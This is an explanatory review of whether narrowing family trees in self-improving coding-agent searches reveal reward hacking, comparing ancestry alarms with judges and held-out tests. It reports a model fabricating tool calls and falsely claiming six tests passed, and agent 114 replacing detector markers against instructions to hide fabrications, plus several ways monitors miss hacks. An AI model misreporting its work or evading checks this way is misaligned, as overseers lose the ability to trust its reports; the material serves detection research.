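Even so, the family tree became uneven. Zhang and colleagues describe a burst of innovations built on agent 24, which had replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that changed a specific piece of text. An alarm based on recent ancestry might well have gone off, even though this change was a real improvement.

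The overall gains also carried over to another benchmark. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, twice as many as the original agent, although the search had never used those tasks to select agents.

A separate model read the agent's logs and the task's private tests to suggest each improvement, so it could have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

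### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, the search did produce an exploit. When its prompt contained a very long history, the language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce these fabrications with the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing each agent on three SWE-bench tasks.

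The check relied on special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding such imitations, and up to two if the model also used tools in every call.

Over 150 iterations, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 through changes that first improved the logging and then tried to deal with invented tool calls, for example by deleting them from the output. Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second replaced the markers that the detector looked for with a different record format, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could go on inventing tool calls undetected.

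The published evidence for the exploit is the code change, which shows the deleted lines. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents, and report that hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible. But the agent's own code wrote the markers, so the check depended on data that each candidate supplied about itself. Recording tool calls outside the agent's code would have prevented this exploit.

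The family tree would probably not have revealed the exploit. An agent with a perfect score cannot become a parent, so if this run used the selection rule unchanged, agent 114 had no descendants and did not show up in C.

A slightly less successful hack would have been almost as hard to detect. If the scores are halved to fit the rule's scale from 0 to 1, a hack with 1.9 points gets only 2% more weight than agent 96, because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top. Both the hack and the honest agent 96 would have had more descendants than the weak agents.

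The speed of the improvement is a better clue. A perfect score after two edits is a reason to read the code when another line had needed a longer series of changes to reach 1.67. It doesn't prove exploitation, since a simple fix can also raise the score quickly, and the best programs in EvoTrace also had short lineages.

### Selecting on descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question whether an agent's own score is the right basis for choosing parents. An agent may solve many tasks but produce poor successors, while a mediocre one may start a productive line. Their method scores each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

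clade score = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose agent A passed 4 of 10 tasks and its three children passed 22 of 30, while agent B passed 6 of 10 and its three children passed 10 of 30. B's own score is higher, but A's clade score is 65% and B's is 40%.

The method chooses a parent by drawing a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade score and picking the agent with the highest draw. More test results make the distribution narrower. In a direct comparison at the start of a search, A would beat B about 99% of the time. The method also narrows all the distributions as the budget runs out, so later choices favour the leading clades more strongly.

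This rule is designed to concentrate ancestry, because each successful descendant makes its ancestors more likely to have further children. High concentration is then a sign that the method is working as intended. The rule would also concentrate ancestry if the descendants succeeded through an inherited exploit. If an honest agent passed 5 of 10 tasks but its exploiting descendants passed 95 of 100, its clade score would be 91%. The search would favour the honest ancestor as well as the exploiters, and some of the ancestor's new children might not carry the exploit.

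Wang and colleagues tested how well different scores predict an agent's best descendant. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. They weighted each prediction by the number of test results behind it and excluded results that would have made prediction too easy for the clade score. SICA is a self-improving coding agent that edits its own full codebase, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

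| Method and score | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, clade score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The comparison is imperfect because each correlation comes from the tree that its own method grew. Without the weighting, the clade score's lead over SICA on SWE-bench shrinks, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.44. Still, the low correlations for agents' own scores suggest that a high-scoring agent won't necessarily produce a large and successful line of descendants, whether or not its score is genuine.

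With 800 task evaluations each, the clade-based method reached 56.7% on the 60-task SWE-bench subset and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. A larger run, which is a better test of whether the gains were real, raised the score on the 500 tasks used for selection from 53.2% to 61.4%. The score also rose from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. Most of the improvement carried over to new tasks, even though the search favoured some families by design.

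Clades could also help check benchmark scores against held-out tasks. Ten held-out tasks give only a rough estimate of one agent's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the typical error is about 16 percentage points. Pooling a hundred results across a clade reduces that error to 5 points if the results are independent, which would make it easier to spot a clade whose benchmark score far exceeds its held-out score.

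### Hyperagents and the Mendel Gödel Machine

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding. Its agents can rewrite both the code that solves the tasks and the procedure that proposes improvements. The archive works in much the same way, but the midpoint of the selection curve is now the average of the three highest scores in the archive instead of 50%, so it rises as agents improve. Agents with perfect scores are no longer excluded from selection.

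These changes would make a takeover much easier. If an archive's best honest agents score 60%, an exploit that scores 100% would get 4.5 times the weight of an honest leader, before the penalty for children. Once three agents have the exploit, the midpoint would be 100% and the ratio would rise to 28. Under the original rule, an exploit scoring 99% would get only 1.4 times the weight of an honest leader, however many copies there were. With the changes, an exploit would be more likely to lead to concentration among recent additions, but a real breakthrough with the same score would spread just as fast.

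The archive itself seems important. In five runs per method, the median score on held-out tasks for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper was 0.71 with the archive and 0 without it. On held-out tasks for designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the medians were 0.37 and 0.12. The researchers caution that hiding these tasks prevents agents from copying the answers but doesn't stop them from gaming the scores used during the search.

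They also used the family tree to find agents that were good at improving others. From each earlier run, they picked the agent whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving less credit for gains that took more generations. They then gave these agents 50 attempts to build a grader for mathematics solutions, a task the earlier runs had not included. The best resulting graders had a median score of 0.63, while those built by the original agent scored 0. Ancestry had helped identify a useful ability that an agent's own task score did not measure. The project's logs, including code changes and test results, are public, so others could measure ancestry concentration in these runs.

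The family tree is less reliable in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the clade-based selection but adds new ways of making a child. In one of them, cross-lineage hybridization, an agent that failed a task receives a record of how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The failing agent adapts what it can learn to its own code, and the system attaches the child only to the failing agent's lineage.

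When one agent has passed a task and another has failed it, the system uses the successful agent as the example, so an agent that passes by cheating can easily become the example for the rest. The system also gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed, which creates more chances for such comparisons. An exploit could spread this way without raising C, as it could through the example programs in OpenEvolve's prompts.

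Suppose a population consists of ten lineages of equal size, and nine of them have copied an exploit from the tenth. If only recorded parents count as ancestors, C is 0.10. If half the ancestry of every agent in those nine lineages is instead credited to the agent it copied, the tenth lineage accounts for 55% of the total and C is 0.33. The second calculation is possible only if the archive records which agent each one copied.

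On Polyglot, this system raised the score of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around it. Liu and colleagues then gave the evolved code to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%, so the improvements did not depend on one model. However, both scores come from the same benchmark.

### The lineage exponent

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models what happens when AI systems keep designing their successors for a very long time. The programs form a tree that never returns to an earlier design. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give to its descendants.

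Let Z(s) be the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. Each generation multiplies Z by the lineage's current average fitness. The lineage exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s), as s grows without limit.

It is the long-run growth factor per generation. If the growth never settles down, Harris uses upper and lower limits instead.

A program's own fitness affects only the first step of its lineage's growth. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 1.2. A's lineage starts out three times as large, but B's has the higher lineage exponent (1.2 versus 1.1), so it overtakes A's in the 14th generation and eventually makes up almost the whole population. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly judges agents by their descendants, but it measures success on tasks rather than growth.

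A descendant's growth exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's shrinks to a negligible share of the population. If each generation also has a single program with the highest exponent, the whole population will eventually descend from that program. In this model, an extremely narrow family tree is the normal long-run result of differences in growth, with or without deception.

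Fitness doesn't have to rise, since a program could keep designing worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only reproduces itself. An archive also protects old designs from loss, but it doesn't meet this condition exactly, because a stored agent doesn't keep copying itself.

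Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. Programs inherit the two traits independently, and neither trait limits the other. Under the locking condition, both parts approach their highest reachable values. If capability can contribute up to 1 and deception up to 0.5, the population approaches a fitness of 1.5, which only programs that are both highly capable and highly deceptive can reach.

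The shape of the tree depends only on each program's total score. If a program gets 0.9 from capability and 0.3 from deception, its branch grows as fast as that of a program with those amounts reversed, provided their successors have matching totals.

The result depends on strong assumptions, including that a program can maximize both deception and capability. This might not hold if deception used up effort that could otherwise go into capability. The model also leaves out communication between programs, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different lineages, so it doesn't cover hybrids like those in the Mendel Gödel Machine. It follows proportions without random variation, but chance matters a great deal in small archives, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run on SWE-bench added only about 41 working agents. That run's 80 iterations are also far from the long run that the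 result describes.

Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, because human judges can reward programs for appearing useful. He says this would remove the pressure to deceive people but would not eliminate reward hacking. Reward hacking like Agent 114's would still be possible, since its perfect score came from an automatic check.

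## What a concentrated family tree does and does not show

In Harris's model, a branch grows at the same rate whether its score comes from capability or from deception. The same is true in real searches, where family trees also narrow for reasons unrelated to capability or deception. The table compares these causes.

| Search method | Family tree? | What narrows it without hacking | Evidence that narrowing accompanies scorer error | Likeliest false alarm | Likeliest miss |
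|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Only if winners seed new rounds | Seeding each round with one winner | None; true reward fell without any tree | A repeated search that is really improving | Any exploit in a single round |
| Particle filters | Yes | Chance and uneven weights | None; lineages also merge under a correct likelihood | Ordinary merging in a small population | A biased likelihood that leaves the weights just as even |
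| Step-scored reasoning | Yes, except in best-of-n | Sharp weights and hard problems | Accuracy rose with effective sample size (ESS), but difficulty could explain it | A single surviving lineage with the right answer | A style that the reward model overrates in every lineage |
| Population-based training | Yes | Repeated copying, even among equals | None | A network with a real, lasting lead | A trick that every network learns separately |
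| Genetic programming | Yes | Lexicase selection and honest sweeps | None; some of the narrowest trees came from successful runs | A nearly correct program that fathers most of a generation | An exploit of one test among hundreds |
| Evolutionary coding agents | Yes | Small islands and short lineages | One run whose top 69 programs shared an exploit, with no published tree | A real breakthrough | An exploit that arises repeatedly or spreads through prompts |
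| Self-modifying agents | Yes | Selection that favours productive families | None; the clearest exploit probably had no descendants | A useful new tool that many agents inherit | An exploit that agents copy across lineages |

Only two rows contain evidence for the link, and in both it is indirect. Low ESS makes lineages merge faster, but the reasoning experiments measured weights and accuracy, not ancestry. The 69 programs could have formed one family or several.

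### What the proxy scores already reveal

There is also a general reason to doubt the link. It is an argument from first principles, not a published result.

Suppose a search picks parents using only proxy scores and chance, and two candidates both score 10, one through an exploit and the other through real quality. Because their scores are equal, each has the same chance of having any given number of children. Learning that one of them had thirty children therefore doesn't help identify which is the exploit.

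In symbols, let S be the record of proxy scores at the moment of selection, Q the candidates' true quality, and K the number of times the rule picks each candidate. The premise is that P(K | S, Q) = P(K | S). Bayes' rule then gives

P(Q | S, K) = P(Q | S).

A family also grows because its later members score well, but those scores are also recorded. Ancestry concentration, C, combines many selection decisions, none of which provides information about true quality beyond the scores.

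Parent links matter only because a child's score has to be interpreted alongside its parent's. A score of 10 is surprising if the parent scored 2 but not if it scored 9. Once the record connects each score to the parent's, the fact that selection favoured a particular line gives no further evidence about true quality. An observer should reach the same conclusions as if a fixed timetable had assigned the same parents and the children had received the same scores.

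The premise doesn't hold in many searches. Some of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve stopped runs that were exploiting loopholes, and a person who deletes suspicious branches is selecting on something closer to true quality. Deleting branches can also narrow the tree. If five of six equal families are exploiting a flaw and someone removes them, C rises from 0.17 to 1, even though the remaining family isn't exploiting the flaw.

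Automatic checks have a similar effect when they influence selection. In Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a program flagged as a hack can't become a parent. Suppose half of the high scorers are hacks, and the check catches 90% of hacks while wrongly flagging 2% of honest programs. A high scorer that has become a parent must have passed the check, so the chance that it is a hack falls from 50% to about 9%. Its descendants had to pass as well, but a check that misses a trick once will probably miss it again.

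Copying rules can also depend on a program's content. The OpenEvolve archive in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* sorts programs into cells by length and by how much their code differs. An exploit that deletes most of a program could land in a cell for short programs and survive there with little competition, so its survival would depend on its code as well as its score. But anyone can measure a program's length without consulting the tree.

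### When the tree is a useful summary

A search can leave thousands of scores, and few people will read them all. C reduces part of that record to one number, which could be useful even if it adds no information. C works best as a warning sign if exploits cause sudden, large jumps in score that descendants inherit, while real improvements come in small steps.

Some exploits cause such jumps. In the transaction-scheduling task studied by Oved and colleagues, the highest score was 21,277 with the exploit and about 4,400 without it. But the exploit that kept a language model's whole working memory scored only about 5% higher than the best legitimate program in its run.

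Legitimate improvements aren't always gradual either. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the dominant pattern in their EvoTrace runs as a large jump in score followed by a flat stretch. In one run, just moving a definition earlier in the file raised the score by 9,248 points, presumably because the parent program hadn't compiled. They also took a program from the middle of a run and automatically tuned its numerical constants. After 24 evaluations it scored 0.886, while the original search had reached only 0.521 in 100 iterations. An edit that found those constants during the search would have raised the score by 70% without any exploit.

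### How much an alarm should change the estimate

The value of an alarm depends on how common hacking is, as well as on how often the alarm is wrong. Suppose 8% of runs are hacked, and the tree becomes concentrated in 90% of hacked runs and 60% of clean ones. Of 1,000 runs, 80 are hacked and 72 of those set off the alarm. So do 552 of the 920 clean runs. The chance that a run with an alarm is hacked is therefore

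72 / (72 + 552) = 11.5%.

An alarm raises the probability that a run is hacked from 8% to 11.5%. The absence of an alarm is a little more informative, because it lowers the probability to 2.1% (8 of the 376 remaining runs).

These rates are invented, but real rates of hacking vary enough to change the result greatly. Oved and colleagues found hacking in 3 of 120 runs on transaction scheduling and 22 of 120 on PRISM. At those rates, a run that set off the same alarm would have a 4% chance of involving hacking on transaction scheduling and a 25% chance on PRISM. They found no exploits on circle packing, so every alarm there would have been false.

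A neutral baseline could remove many of the false alarms. Suppose that chance concentrates the tree in 45% of clean runs, and honest takeovers in another 15%. The researchers run the same selection procedure on random scores and set the threshold at the value of C that only 5% of those runs exceed. The alarm still goes off for the honest takeovers and for 5% of the other clean runs, or about 19% of all clean runs. It also catches fewer hacked runs, because chance had concentrated some of their trees. If it catches 70% of them, 233 runs set off the alarm, and 56 of those (24%) are hacked.

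With this baseline, the alarm misses 24 hacked runs instead of eight. Even if a baseline removed every alarm due to chance, so that the only false alarms left came from takeovers that involved no hacking, the probability that a flagged run is hacked would still be only 29%.

Subtracting the average baseline helps when comparing runs with different population sizes, copying rules or distances back to the founders, because their baselines differ. When all the runs have the same settings, subtraction alone doesn't help, because it lowers every value of C by the same amount, and a threshold lowered by that amount gives the same alarms. The improvement in this example comes from raising the threshold above the range that chance usually produces.

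### Tracing an exploit to its origin

Family trees have a second use, which is to find where an exploit began. This requires parent links but not a concentrated tree, so it also works for an exploit with few descendants. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a suspicious high scorer, for example from the dominant family, and follow its parent links back.
2. Find the edits where the proxy score jumped.
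3. Read those edits.
4. Score the programs just before and after each one with a held-out evaluator.
5. If an edit's gain disappears, remove the edited program and every descendant that also fails, then resume the search from its parent.

An invented lineage shows why the held-out score is necessary.

| Step in the lineage | Proxy score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 46 | 45 |
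| 2 | 71 | 69 |
| 3 | 72 | 70 |
| 4 | 90 | 22 |
| 5 | 92 | 24 |

The largest jump, at step 2, is a real improvement. The exploit first appears at step 4, with a smaller jump, and the held-out score collapses. The program at step 5 might still contain a useful change, so someone should read it before deleting it.

The best programs in EvoTrace were typically four to six steps from the initial program, so a researcher could re-score the whole lineage to find where an exploit entered. For a lineage of 60 steps, it is quicker to test the middle program and keep halving the part that must contain the change, which takes about six tests. Halving works only if the exploit, once present, stays in the lineage.

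The search for memory rules is a real example of most of these steps. The researchers read the code of the exploit from iteration 1264, disqualified it, and reported the sound program from iteration 1073 as the run's result.

They also took the exploit as evidence that the evaluator was missing a rule. For programs that choose positions one by one, the evaluator now requires exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none out of range. It classes violations as invalid output instead of scoring them. The researchers proposed a change of about ten lines to the search tool, so that it would reject edits outside the block that the model may rewrite.

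Removing one family may not remove the exploit from the archive. Two other searches in the same project produced it separately, and flawed programs can also serve as examples in the prompts used to generate unrelated programs. Any new check should therefore run on the whole archive, not just on the descendants of the first program caught.

Some systems already keep the necessary records. *EvoMaestro* (2026), which aims to make program evolution easier to interpret and steer, describes trees in which each entry can hold a program's code, scores, changes and the model's reasoning. It also describes edits that combine two or more parents. A researcher tracing an exploit through such an edit has to follow every parent.

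### Detectors that examine the work itself

Other methods look for hacking directly in a program, or in the record of how an agent wrote it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult contest problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, because they could read the visible tests and edit the script that ran them. The researchers compared language-model judges, held-out tests and a check for edited test files, and reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

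The judges worked well on clear problems. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on these problems and missed no known hacks, but the paper's percentages imply that the two agents used to test the judges produced only about four hacks there. Most of the 12 hacks from these agents came from nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or were wrong. GPT-5 missed two of the 12. The researchers only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged, so these figures may leave out some hacks.

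Held-out tests added little. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, three were shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other shortcuts passed all the tests. Some hacks failed the visible tests, so checking only successful solutions would have missed them. That matters less in a search, which would rarely select a program that fails its tests.

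The next table compares these judges with the two ancestry alarms, again assuming that 8% of runs are hacked. The ancestry rates are the invented ones from above. Gabor and colleagues report both judges' rates, one from their own experiment and one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Alarm | Hacked cases flagged | Clean cases flagged | Chance that a flagged case is hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
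| Concentrated tree | 90% | 60% | 11.5% |
| Concentration above the neutral range | 70% | 19% | 24% |
| Judge in METR's tests | 83% | 4.6% | 61% |
| Judge in EvilGenie | 83% | 1% | 88% |

The judges assessed individual attempts, so these figures would apply to a search only if the judge read one program per run, such as the winner. Reading every program would create many more chances for a false alarm. Ancestry could still help as a second signal. If its errors were unrelated to the judge's, an ancestry alarm above the neutral range would raise METR's 61% to about 85%.

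Judges do worse on longer and more varied work. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built TRACE, a dataset of 517 records of coding sessions averaging 26 turns. An AI agent wrote the sessions, and three software engineers reviewed them. Hacks appear in 268 of the records and cover 54 categories.

The best detector, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The paper defines the measure this way, though it sometimes describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for hacked and clean sessions. On the full dataset, flipping a coin would score about 50%, while a detector that raised no false alarms but caught only one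 hack in ten would score 43%. A detector can therefore score low because it is too cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 did behave this way, raising no false alarms but missing many hacks.

Family trees could also help choose which programs a judge compares. A program's parent and siblings would make a natural comparison group because they share most of its code. Deshpande and colleagues found a gain from comparison using shuffled groups of sessions, so the benefit of using relatives is untested.

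*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, found the same weakness with long sessions. It tested six language models on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The best model gave a random hacked example a higher suspicion score than a random clean one about 96% of the time. But the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT, the two datasets of long sessions with tools. The datasets differ in other ways too, so length may not be the cause. Vesper's agents also work in long sessions with tools, so a judge that read their full records might have similar trouble.

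Training a detector on known hacks doesn't reliably fix this. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. The model got better at ranking hacked examples above clean ones on five datasets and much worse on the other.

Direct detectors can also work earlier than C, because they can examine the first program that uses an exploit, whereas C barely changes until that program has descendants. Some may work even earlier. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examined language models' internal activity as they wrote and found that signs of hacking often appeared there before they appeared in the final output, although it used a single benchmark and a few families of models.

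### An experiment to test ancestry as a detector

Ancestry concentration still needs to be tested as a detector of exploits. Researchers could plant known flaws in an evaluator, then compare the ancestry of exploits with that of genuine breakthroughs that earn the same score. Circle packing would suit this test because a program can check every packing exactly. The experiment would need five kinds of run.

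| Kind of run | Evaluator | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Gives random scores | Measure the range of C that chance produces |
| Ordinary | Sound | Let the search proceed |
| Rare exploit | Has a flaw that few edits would trigger | Insert one exploiting program at a random point |
| Common exploit | Has a flaw that many edits could trigger | Let the search find it |
| Honest breakthrough | Sound | Insert one much better program at a random point |

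Each rare-exploit run would have a matching breakthrough run with the same starting population, and the inserted programs would have the same score and enter at the same point in the search. The searches could start from poor packings so that a real improvement could raise the score by a large amount. The exploit would then report the score of a good packing without producing one.

If the argument from proxy scores is right, C should rise equally in both kinds of run as long as later scores are also alike. Those scores might differ, for example because an exploit that reports a fixed score can't improve further while a good packing can. The researchers should therefore test whether C improves the prediction of hacking after accounting for the full record of scores. The common-exploit runs would test the opposite weakness, that C could miss hacking, because hacks invented repeatedly could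 fill the population while the tree stays wide.

The researchers should set the alarm's threshold on one group of runs and measure its errors on another. They would report the share of exploit runs it catches and its false-alarm rates on ordinary runs and on breakthrough runs. They would also report its lead time, the number of new programs between the alarm and the moment when exploits make up half the population. A negative lead time would mean the alarm came too late. For comparison, they could run a judge on each new top scorer, re-score it with a held-out evaluator, and try an alarm based only on the largest jump in score.

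If C were high in 90% of exploit runs and 60% of ordinary ones, about 32 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If C were high in 80% of breakthrough runs, distinguishing them from exploit runs would take about 200 of each. In the main experiments by Oved and colleagues, a search of 200 iterations used almost five million tokens on average, so 200 searches would use nearly a billion. Testing the design first on simulated programs of known quality would take much less compute.

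Oved and colleagues also note that they could have avoided all their re-runs by storing one coverage number per candidate. This experiment should likewise store each program's held-out score, its parents, and the examples in its prompt. Other researchers could then use the same runs to test different measures of ancestry, including ones that count copying through prompts.
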